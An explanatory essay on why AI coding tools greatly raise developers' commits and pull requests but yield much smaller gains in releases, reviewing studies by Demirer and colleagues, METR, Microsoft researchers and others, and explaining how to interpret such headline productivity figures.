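# Why measured AI output gains shrink at the point of real-world acceptance

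## The stages between writing code and software that people use

Researchers who study AI at work often find that it greatly increases how much people produce, but has a much smaller effect on the amount of their work that is accepted, released or used. Economists call this shrinking of a gain from one stage of production to the next attenuation. It is easiest to observe in software, because programmers' tools record most of the stages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and collaborating on code. Developers who took up AI tools made 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of code changes, but only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install.

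To predict the 30% figure from the 180% figure without waiting for the releases, one needs to know what happens to code between writing and release.

### Who decides that a change may go on

Suppose a desktop notes app refuses to log in anyone whose email address contains a plus sign. A developer traces the fault to a line that strips the sign before the app looks up the account, and replaces that line with three new ones. The fix changes the file that handles logins and the file that holds its tests. So far, only the developer has judged whether the work is good.

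Next the developer saves the edited files as a commit, with a short description. Commits usually sit on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main code. To get the repair into the app, the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a code base, submitted for others to review. This is normally the last decision the developer makes alone. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the PR gathers the commits, the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated checks in one place.

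The project's automated checks first test the repair by building the app, running its tests and scanning the code. If the new login test fails, the developer has to try again. Then a colleague reads the changed lines and either approves them or requests changes. The project's settings determine how binding that review is. Under the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own PRs, and a developer who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, cannot approve the PR that Copilot then opens. But a reviewer's request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has made such requests binding, and owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

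Merging a PR means accepting it into the main code base, and the person who does this is often the PR's author. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance repairs by coding agents, includes a comparison of human and agent PRs in five repositories (the places where projects keep their code). Of the human PRs that no third party had approved, 61% were merged anyway, 88% of them by the author. A count of merged PRs therefore mixes changes that a colleague approved with changes that the author merged without anyone else's approval.

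Sometimes code is accepted without a person's approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since September 2026 administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires, though the setting is off by default. At the web-hosting company Vercel, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) reported in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent now reviews and merges more than half of the PRs in one large code base, and that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Public projects seem to have moved the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. They add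 that such comparisons can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Two teams with the same number of merges may therefore have reviewed their code with very different amounts of care.

A merged repair doesn't help a customer who still has the old version of the app. Someone first has to package the current code as a release, which only people with write permission can do, according to GitHub's *About releases*. They choose when to do it, and one release may include dozens of merged changes, so the login repair may wait for weeks. Many websites skip this stage because merged changes go live automatically. The customer then decides whether to install the update and try logging in again. GitHub counts how often people download a release, but not how many of them can then log in.

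### Four meanings of "more output"

The usual measures of a programmer's output come from different stages of this path, and they differ in who has already approved the work.

| Kind of measure | Common examples | Who has judged the work by then |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Lines changed, files touched, commits, PRs opened, projects worked on | The author, at most |
| Accepted output | PRs merged | A reviewer, or whoever could merge without one |
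| Released output | Releases, new apps in an app store | The people who run the project |
| Used output | Downloads, installs, ratings, active users | The people the software is for |

A team that adopts an AI tool might open 40 pull requests in a month, up from 20 in the same month a year earlier. It might merge 24 instead of 18 and ship five releases instead of four, while its number of active users stays the same. Depending on which figure they used, its managers could truthfully report that output had doubled, risen by a third, risen by a quarter or not changed.

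The name of a measure doesn't always show what it measures, as the definitions used by Demirer and colleagues illustrate. Their PR figure counts all requests created, whether or not anyone merged them, so it measures activity. Their line count adds deletions to additions, so a developer who removes a thousand useless lines scores as highly as one who writes a thousand. Their commit count may reflect more than activity, because they collected developers' work only from the main branches of repositories. Many of the commits that developers made themselves had therefore probably been accepted by a reviewer, or at least by the project's owner, before they were counted. Rejection would then explain less of the gap between commits and releases than one might expect.

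Their release figure counts, for each developer and week, how many of the projects the developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks put out at least one release. A project that ships three versions in a week counts once, and a developer gets credit for a release that a colleague published. Counting commits also takes care, because copying a project on GitHub copies its whole history. The researchers found 18.7% of distinct commits in more than one repository and had to remove the duplicates.

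Activity counts have another weakness, which Nicole Forsgren and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 ACM Queue article on SPACE, their framework for developer productivity. Activity can rise because a team has better tools or because its members are working long hours to force a release through bad systems and poor planning, and the count looks the same in both cases. Forsgren and colleagues therefore advised managers never to reward or penalize developers based on activity counts alone.

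### How far along the path each tool reaches

Coding tools have come in three generations, and the newer ones take over more of the path.

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used autocomplete tool based on a large language model. On the login bug, autocomplete might finish the replacement line once the developer has found the fault and begun to type. It helps only with writing code, and people do everything after that at their old speed.

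Sync agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes the task in a prompt and watches as the agent navigates the code, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work. Claude Code works this way when run on the developer's own machine. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, a sync agent produces code and files itself, subject to the developer's approval. It also speeds up commits and PRs, for example by summarizing the changes, but the developer still makes them.

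An async agent works without supervision. The developer assigns it the bug report and comes back later to a finished proposal. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* distinguishes this kind of agent from the "agent mode" in a developer's editor. The cloud agent researches the code, plans its changes and makes them on a branch, covering every stage up to and including the PR. In practice, sync and async use aren't strictly separate, since developers can run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely they want to watch.

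When people wrote every pull request (PR), a rise in PRs opened meant at least that their writers thought the work was worth submitting. That no longer follows, because an async agent can open a PR that nobody has looked at.

Demirer and colleagues give none of the three generations of tools a role in releases. Their study has no release estimate for async agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, these agents cannot release software directly. The scheme describes tools that developers adopted between 2022 and 2025, and it leaves the review of an agent's PR to people. Copilot can now approve PRs, so that part is already out of date for projects that enable the feature.

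### Multipliers and the surviving share

Percentages are a poor way to compare gains at two stages because they are easy to misread. "180% more" means 2.8 times the original amount, though it sounds like 1.8 times. Dividing the percentage gain by 100 and adding 1 gives the multiplier, so a 30% gain is a multiplier of 1.3 and no gain is a multiplier of 1.

To express how much of a gain gets through from one stage to a later one, divide the logarithms of the two multipliers:

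surviving share = ln(later multiplier) ÷ ln(earlier multiplier)

Dividing the log of the gain in releases (ln 1.3, about 0.26) by the log of the gain in commits (ln 2.8, about 1.03) gives a surviving share of about 25%. Demirer and colleagues call this ratio between neighbouring stages the "log-survival ratio".

The simpler ratio of the percentage gains, 30% divided by 180%, or 17%, depends on the size of the gain even when the relation between the stages stays the same. If every doubling of commits multiplies releases by 1.19, then one, two and three doublings raise commits by 100%, 300% and 700% and releases by 19%, 41% and 68%. The simple ratio falls from 19% to 14% to 10%, while the surviving share stays at 25%.

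The formula also gives the later multiplier, which is the earlier multiplier raised to the power of the surviving share. If a team doubles its commits and the surviving share is 25%, it should expect about 19% more releases (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). This assumes that the share is the same for gains of every size, but in the model that Demirer and colleagues fit to their data, the share falls as the gain grows, because extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages.

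A share of 100% means the whole gain carried over to the later stage, and 0% means none of it did. The share can exceed 100% if a tool also helps directly at the later stage. The share is useless when the earlier gain is close to zero, because the formula divides by that gain.

The two multipliers should also cover the same tools, but in the worked case their coverage differs slightly. The 2.8 includes commits by async agents, while the 1.3 excludes their releases because there was no estimate for them. Without async agents, the commit gain is about 140%, a multiplier of 2.4, and the surviving share is 30%. With or without them, more than two-thirds of the gain, measured in logarithms, is lost between commit and release.

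A gain in code output could fail to show up in released software for several reasons. The gain may never have been that large, if the count rose without more work being done or if developers took up AI just as they were getting busy. Reviewers may reject more of the work. In the five repositories in *Merged, Not Measured*, 41% of agent PRs were accepted, against 80% of human ones. There may also be too few reviewers to read it all. Rework, meaning fixing, reverting or rewriting accepted code, may cancel part of the gain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this, since coding agents consistently raised the complexity of the code and the number of warnings it triggered. Perhaps few people want the extra software, which would give its makers little reason to release it. Some releases may also come too late to be counted in a study that follows developers for 30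 weeks after they adopt a tool.

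## Finding which stage a reported gain measures

Reports that AI raised programmers' output by 741%, 180%, 65% or 20% may all describe the same study. Demirer and colleagues estimated gains at six stages of software production and for three generations of tools, and each of these figures is for a different combination of stage and tool generation. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know something about how the researchers produced them.

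### How the researchers compared developers

They combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. They then looked for the first sign that each developer had used a given tool. For autocomplete, this was the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, it was the first time the developer committed a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool reads for instructions. Async agents are easier to detect because Copilot's agent opens PRs from its own account and Codex gives its branches a recognizable prefix.

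The researchers then paired each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. They drew these matches from a pool of more than two million people who had never adopted any of the tools in the study. For example, if a developer first committed a CLAUDE.md file on June 10, 2025, the researchers selected people from the pool who had opened a PR on June 10, 2024. They chose the one whose commits over the preceding 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's.

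Next they divided each person's weekly output by that person's average for the 11 weeks. If the adopter went from 4 commits a week to 9, a rise of 125%, and the match went from 4 to 5, a rise of 25%, the pair contributed a gain of 100 percentage points. The published figure is the average over all pairs.

Using the previous year for comparison avoids two problems. By 2025, many developers who showed no public sign of AI use were probably using it privately, so comparing adopters with them would have understated the effect. Developers who still avoided AI in 2025 may also have been less active in ways the records don't show, which would have overstated the effect.

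The estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because the first weeks are misleading. People often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period or briefly experiment with it. In the first week after adopting a sync agent, developers made 259% more commits and changed 1,870% more lines than matched developers, but much of that increase soon faded.

To see how much of the lasting gain might also come from busy spells, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration and computing features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers detected its adoption from a configuration file, much as they did for Claude Code. The table gives all four results as percentage gains over matched developers in weeks 21 to 30. The number after each ± is the standard error, and the true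 value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | GitHub Pro (no AI) | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 ± 18 | 741 ± 19 | 179 ± 81 | 183 ± 31 |
| Files touched | 51 ± 5 | 187 ± 4 | 26 ± 16 | 68 ± 6 |
| Commits | 36 ± 3 | 109 ± 3 | 14 ± 11 | 23 ± 4 |
| PRs opened | 11 ± 3 | 65 ± 2 | −23 ± 15 | 22 ± 4 |
| Projects worked on | 14 ± 2 | 26 ± 1 | 4 ± 6 | 4 ± 2 |
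| Releases | 10 ± 4 | 20 ± 3 | 8 ± 15 | 12 ± 5 |

The gains from both kinds of AI tool shrink sharply from lines to releases. Demirer and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that their method didn't create this pattern, since the non-AI effects are much smaller at every stage. The non-AI effects are much smaller than those of sync agents, which would still have raised commits by about 86% even if the whole Docker effect came from a busy spell. But they aren't much smaller than those of autocomplete. Docker adopters gained more than autocomplete adopters in files, PRs and releases, and nearly as much in lines.

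Even for sync agents, the gain in releases could be close to zero. Subtracting Docker's 12% from their 20% leaves 8 points, with a standard error of about 5. This is a harsh test, though, because Docker may itself help people release software, and some of those who adopted it in 2025 were probably using AI by then. Comparing with GitHub Pro avoids the second problem because the study's subscribers date from 2022, but there are fewer than 1,200 of them, so the estimates are too imprecise to settle much.

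### Where the 180% comes from

The study's best-known figures, 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, are not in the table. Demirer and colleagues call them cumulative effects and calculated them by adding the separate gains from the three generations of tools. Async agents added commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output. Adding this to 36% for autocomplete and 109% for sync agents gives 179%, which they round to 180%. For releases, the sum is 10% plus 20%.

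The autocomplete figure describes people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025, so no group of developers went from no AI to 180% more commits. The 180% total also depends on adding the gains. Compounding them would give about 230%. The sum is a reasonable summary of how much the tools have improved, but an individual team's before-and-after figure isn't directly comparable with it.

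Press reports were often wrong or vague about which tools a number described. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) paired the 741% rise in lines of code with the 20% rise in releases, and both figures are for sync agents. But it attributed the 741% to autonomous async agents, whose figure is 658%. Quartz (2026) attributed both numbers to "the latest AI coding tools", though async agents were newer. IT Brew attributed them to sync agents, as the paper does. Eastwood, writing for MIT Sloan, used only the cumulative figures.

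These slips can make the loss from commits to releases look steeper than either set of estimates shows. About 25% of the gain survives from commits to releases, both for sync agents alone and in the cumulative figures. Combining the cumulative 180% for commits with the sync agents' 20% for releases gives 18%.

The starting stage matters even more. For sync agents, 9% of a gain in lines survives to release, compared with 25% of a gain in commits and 37% of a gain in PRs opened. A discount calculated for one of these measures can't be applied to a gain in another.

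### Differences between tools

The 20% average for sync agents covers some tools whose users released much more software and others whose users released no more than before.

| Tool | Commits | PRs opened | Releases | Developers in the release estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 199 ± 7 | 146 ± 7 | 29 ± 6 | 2,800 |
| GitHub's sync agent | 43 ± 7 | 21 ± 6 | 1 ± 8 | 964 |
| OpenAI Codex (the developers' own work) | 94 ± 5 | 62 ± 4 | 0 ± 4 | 3,033 |

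Of the two results near zero, the one for Codex users is more precise. They almost doubled their own commits, but a rise in releases of more than about 9% is unlikely. The estimate for GitHub's sync agent has a standard error of 8, so it is compatible with anything from a 15% fall in releases to an 18% rise.

Three tools with gains of 29%, 1% and 0% can't average 20%. The rest of the gain comes from developers who adopted GitHub's async agent. They make up about half of the developers in the release estimate, and an appendix chart shows their releases rising by 38%. The researchers count them as sync adopters because people who take up an async agent also use sync agents about five times as much, according to Microsoft's data.

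The study separates the two kinds of tool by attributing commits in agent-opened PRs to the async agent and all other commits to the sync agent. This works for commits, but a single release can contain code from both, so the 20% probably includes some of the async agents' contribution.

The differences may come from the tools or from the people who chose them. Claude Code runs mainly from a text command line, so it may attract programmers who are more skilled and would gain more from any tool. Codex adopters were less active to begin with, making a median of 1.8 commits a week compared with 3 for Claude Code adopters. Demirer and colleagues say their method can't separate the two explanations, so a team that uses Claude Code may not see the 29% gain.

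The estimates also depend on when the gain is measured. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits held steady through the summer and fall of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. The gain didn't rise this way among early adopters of autocomplete, whose tool ran on the same model throughout. The study covers adoptions through December 2025 and data through March 2026, so it doesn't include the models that developers use now.

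### How the way of counting affects the result

Part of the fall from 741% to 20% may only mean that AI writes longer code. Coding agents tend to be wordy, and a program with twice as many lines isn't twice as useful. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files, but reply that it can't affect the number of commits, PRs or releases. They also point out that autocomplete's gains shrink in the same way, even though the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. This point is weak, because a developer can accept a long suggestion as easily as a short one. The simplest response is to start from commits instead of lines, and the sync agents' gain still falls from 109% to 20%.

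Commits can also change in size. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes smaller and more frequent commits as increasingly normal. If AI leads people to save the same work in more pieces, the number of commits will rise even if people do no more work. Demirer and colleagues argue that this would hide attenuation, because it would inflate the counts at the later stages. They also found that the number of lines per commit didn't fall.

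The first answer holds for the step from lines to commits, but not for the step from commits to releases, where extra commits make the loss look bigger than it is. The second answer assumes that a line of code represents as much work as it did before. If AI code is wordier, a commit can contain as many lines as before but less work. Some of the 109% may come from smaller units of work, and the study can't show how much.

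The PR figure has a different weakness, because it includes rejected proposals. Suppose sync agents raise the number of PRs by 65% while the share that projects accept falls from 80% to 60%. Merged PRs would then rise by only 24%, so rejection alone would explain nearly all of the gap between 65% more PRs and 20% more releases. The researchers don't measure acceptance for the developers in their sample, but they show that the number of merged PRs across all public GitHub projects has risen well above its earlier trend since early 2025, so projects are accepting at least some of the extra proposals.

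**Averages of percentages.** Because each developer's gain is a percentage of that developer's own earlier output, someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two developers, one of whom goes from 1 commit to 2 and the other from 100 to 110. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. (The paper puts the second figure at 5%, having divided by the sum of the two baselines instead of their mean.)

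Real developers differ nearly as much. The least active quarter of sync adopters averaged 0.4 commits a week before adoption and gained 217%. The most active quarter, who had been making more than three-quarters of all the commits, averaged about 21 and gained 62%. Users of the three sync tools in the table gained between 1.2 and 4.1 commits a week. Since sync adopters had averaged 5.8 a week, that is a rise of very roughly 20% to 70%, well short of 109%.

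The researchers prefer their method because it captures what the average user experiences and because raw counts are very noisy. As a check, they divided developers into tenths by earlier activity, estimated the gain in raw numbers for each tenth and averaged the results, leaving out the top and bottom tenths. The estimated gains were 102% to 119% for commits and about 28% for releases, so the gain was still smaller for releases. But the check still gives a tenth of light users the same weight as a tenth of heavy ones.

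The top tenth, which the check leaves out, matters most for total output. Its developers made 12% more commits and opened 9% more PRs, but their releases didn't change (−1% ± 2). For a company whose output comes mainly from very active programmers, these figures are probably better guides than 109% and 20%.

The method divides by earlier output, so the release estimate leaves out anyone who had no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. Only about 12% of the developers in the sync agents' commit estimate also appear in the release estimate, and the figure for Codex is 7%. The 109% gain in commits and the 20% gain in releases therefore describe different groups. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than average, and active developers gain fewer commits. If so, the true drop from the commit gain to the release gain for this group is smaller than the difference between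 the two numbers.

Because of this exclusion, the estimate also misses cases where an AI tool enables someone to publish a program for the first time. Such cases may be common, since the number of new apps increased in three of the four app stores that the same researchers followed.

**What a release contains.** Because a project counts at most once a week, a team that already releases weekly can't raise its count, even if AI lets it put twice as many improvements into each version. This may partly explain why the most active tenth shows no gain, but the paper doesn't address the question directly. GitHub's remark that big quarterly releases are disappearing suggests that releases may be getting smaller on average, which would raise the count. Without data on what went into each release, neither possibility can be ruled out.

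The study is also limited to public projects. Microsoft's records for November 2025 show that the study's method found only 24% of the people who used GitHub's async agent, because the rest used it only in private code. For the people it did find, the method captured 73% of their use.

However, gains shrink inside companies too, not only in open-source projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. It compared firms that took up AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. The exact size of the shrinkage remains uncertain.

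### Classifying a new headline number

*Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months* is a September 2026 press release from Navigara, a company that sells measurements of engineering performance. To use a figure like this, a reader first needs to know the stage it measures, its denominator, its time window and its population.

What a study counted determines which stage its reported gain measures, regardless of words such as "performance", "output" and "shipped". Navigara's subtitle refers to a comparison with "what engineers actually shipped", but the company measured merged commits, which are accepted output, at least one stage before release. It also scored the commits instead of simply counting them, so the 150% is a rise in the company's own score, and a careful reader would want to know what earns a high score.

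Per-developer figures can rise because output grows or because the number of developers falls. If 100 people make 1,000 commits in one month and 50 people make 1,250 in a later month, commits per developer rise by 150%, from 10 to 25, while total commits rise by 25%. The figure also depends on whether "developer" means everyone on the payroll or only those who committed code that month, and on whether an agent's commits count toward the person who started the agent.

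**Time window.** A rise of 150% in 18 months is a multiplier of 2.5, or about 84% a year at a steady pace. The yearly figure can be compared directly with other annual rates. The start and end dates also matter, because a quiet first month or a busy last one can produce much of a gain. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), by a developer at the company Imprint, reports both 115 PRs merged in one calendar week and 170 in his best seven-day stretch, 48% more.

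**Population.** Navigara used 137,592 commits from the public repositories of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Vercel and OpenAI. Several of these companies sell AI coding tools, which gives them a strong incentive to use them heavily. Most of the code at companies such as Google and Meta is private, so the sample may not represent their own engineers. A bank or hospital that applied the 150% figure to its own programmers would be assuming they work like the people who maintain these companies' public projects.

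Restated with these four answers, the claim is that Navigara's score for merged commits in six technology companies' public repositories rose by 150% per developer over 18 months. The closest figure in Demirer and colleagues' study is the 109% gain in commits with sync agents, because Demirer and colleagues also collected commits only from projects' main branches. The two figures are still only loosely comparable, because the 109% is relative to similar developers who didn't have the tools, while Navigara's 150% is a rise over time.

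## Checking that AI caused the gain

A rise over time, such as Navigara's 150%, includes the effect of everything that changed during the period. If a company hires better engineers, drops a slow approval step or raises its output targets in the same months that it buys an AI tool, its managers may credit the tool with all the growth. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't removes the effect of changes that affect everyone. But people usually choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have been different to begin with.

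At Microsoft, engineers who already opened more pull requests (PRs) were more likely to adopt an AI coding tool. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed the company's engineers from January to April 2026, during the rollout of Copilot CLI, a GitHub agent that runs from a text command line. Engineers who had been opening at least two PRs a week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool than engineers who had opened none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it once they had tried it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore have credited the tool with a gap that existed before the rollout.

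Comparing each person with their own past removes these differences, but a person's work still changes from week to week. Suppose an engineer spends one week tracking down a rare crash. She has little to ask an AI for and merges one PR. The next week she builds six features from clear specifications. She uses AI far more and merges far more PRs, but she would have merged more that week without AI too.

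### The autocomplete experiments

If a lottery decides who gets a tool, busy and productive people are equally likely to end up in either group. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three such experiments with 4,867 developers, about 1,500 of them at Microsoft, 300 at Accenture and 3,000 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The experiments began between September 2022 and October 2023, so they tested the autocomplete tools of that period. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access months before everyone else. The manufacturer invited all its developers in random order.

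Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails several months later to get the share above 40%. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the difference in output between developers with and without an offer by the difference in the share using the tool. They report in an online appendix that during the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with an offer completed 3.9% more PRs than those without one. The offer raised the share using Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average over that period, so the gain for those who took it up was about 22% (3.9 ÷ 0.18).

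Across all three companies, using Copilot raised the number of PRs completed per week by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Commits rose by 14%, also with a standard error of 10 points. The 26% applies only to people who used the tool because their company offered it. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, the gain across everyone offered Copilot was 4.7%, too small to distinguish from zero. Applying the 26% to a whole department would therefore have greatly overestimated its gain.

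Cui and colleagues then re-estimated the effect without the lottery, by comparing developers who took up Copilot with coworkers who hadn't. The table shows both sets of estimates as percentage gains in PRs, with standard errors.

| Company | Adopters compared with colleagues | Random offer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8 ± 2 | 27 ± 13 |
| Accenture | 53 ± 9 | 18 ± 19 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 2 ± 2 | 54 ± 43 |
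| All three | 6 ± 2 | 26 ± 10 |

The ordinary comparison gave three times the experimental result at Accenture and less than a third of it at Microsoft. The experimental estimates are too noisy for any single company's gap to prove much, and even the combined gap is only about two standard errors. Still, the table is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that selection always makes the tool look better than it is. Developers might turn to a new assistant when they are falling behind or starting on unfamiliar code, and their output would be low in those weeks with or without it.

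Researchers can also underestimate AI's effect when they can't tell who is using it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in 80 million commits. They estimated that developers who went from writing none of their code with AI to writing 30% of it made only 2.4% more commits per quarter. When a classifier mislabels some human and AI code, heavy and light users look more alike than they are, and the estimated effect shrinks. Daniotti and colleagues think this probably happened and note that randomized trials have generally found larger effects.

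### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 that randomized tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because the tasks were set before the coin flip, developers couldn't inflate the result by splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code. The measured time included making any changes that reviewers asked for.

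Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Changes in task time are easier to compare with other results when converted to multipliers on output per hour. If a task takes 1.19 times as long, a developer finishes 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, times as many tasks per hour. The developers' belief corresponds to a multiplier of 1.25, so their self-reports overstated the multiplier by about half and indicated a speedup when they had slowed down.

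The slowdown result is out of date. Most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that coding agents have long since overtaken, and they worked on very large code bases that they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The size of the developers' misjudgment is a more lasting result, though people can also underestimate the gain from AI. In a lab experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), participants guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, against a measured 55.8%. Some of those guesses came from a control group that had only watched a video about the tool.

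People may also honestly give a number that is too high for a forecaster's purposes. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

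A gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. In a separate note, METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four PRs, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a PR, so she writes four documents and eight PRs.

- Her old day's work would now take six hours, a multiplier of 1.33 (8 ÷ 6).
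- Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a multiplier of 1.5 (12 ÷ 8).

The gain in value lies between the gain measured on her old work and the gain measured on her new work, because she chose to do more PRs but wouldn't have chosen so many if each one still took as long as before. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times PRs, it is 1.41 times what it was. The gap between the measures widens as AI gets better. If AI cuts a PR from five hours to one, the gain is 1.67 times on the old work, 2.24 times in value and 3 times on the new work.

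Estimates of the gain from AI tend to be highest when people are asked how much longer this month's work would have taken without it, and lowest in trials on tasks that people would have done anyway. This ordering assumes that people know roughly how much AI helps on each task, which the developers in Becker and colleagues' study did not.

### Why the next trial was harder to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was similar, but many participants now used agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the estimated change in time per task was -18% for the returning developers, with an interval from -38% to +9%, and -4% for the new ones, with an interval from -15% to +9%. These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both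 intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference or slowed people down.

METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. More developers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI.

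Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If he withholds those three from a randomized trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. On all ten, AI would cut his time from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of over 21%. Random assignment makes the estimate valid for the tasks he submitted, but not for all ten.

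It's also unclear how many hours in the time records belong to each task, because developers who start an agent on one task often work on another while they wait. METR considers this less serious than the missing people and tasks.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Assuming that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the data, raised the estimate to about 20%. The saving could be larger still, because the calculation doesn't allow for tasks like one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, a 90% saving.

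In its February update, METR listed possible redesigns, including higher pay, shorter experiments and giving everyone the same task. It has since tried the last of these in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone got an AI model, nobody had a reason to refuse. But the pilot compared two models with each other, not with working without AI, and it used a single task with an easily measured goal. METR also assessed research speed at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most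 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Heavy weeks and light weeks

Microsoft's autocomplete experiment ended early, in the spring of 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) ruled out a new experiment at the company. One that took Copilot away from people who relied on it would mostly measure the effect of losing a familiar tool, and many of them would switch to another assistant.

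A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks in 2025 used a dose-response design, which tests whether output rises with the amount of AI use. It compared each engineer's weeks with their other weeks. It also adjusted for hours spent in code editors and web browsers, since people who work longer both use Copilot more and finish more pull requests.

| Copilot interactions that week | Share of weeks | PRs completed, compared with weeks of no use |
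|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +41% |

The 41% is for the heaviest weeks only. Averaged over all weeks, including those without Copilot, the gain is very roughly 23%.

Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gain. If it came from engineers having energetic, AI-friendly weeks, their use of Copilot in Word or Outlook should also have been associated with more PRs, but it hardly was. A team deadline would have raised teammates' output too, but that rose only 1% to 2%. Engineers also weren't splitting the same work into smaller pieces, because the gain was largest, at 70%, for PRs that touched seven or more files.

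None of these tests can rule out that some weeks contain work that suits AI. The engineer who goes from hunting a crash to building six features would finish more PRs, including large ones, while her teammates' output and her use of Word stayed the same. The estimate is valid only if, after the adjustments, nothing else drives both Copilot use and PRs in the same week. Heilman and colleagues state this assumption and say that it can't be tested directly. The estimate could also be too low, because adjusting for hours hides much of the benefit if Copilot shortens the working week without changing the number of PRs.

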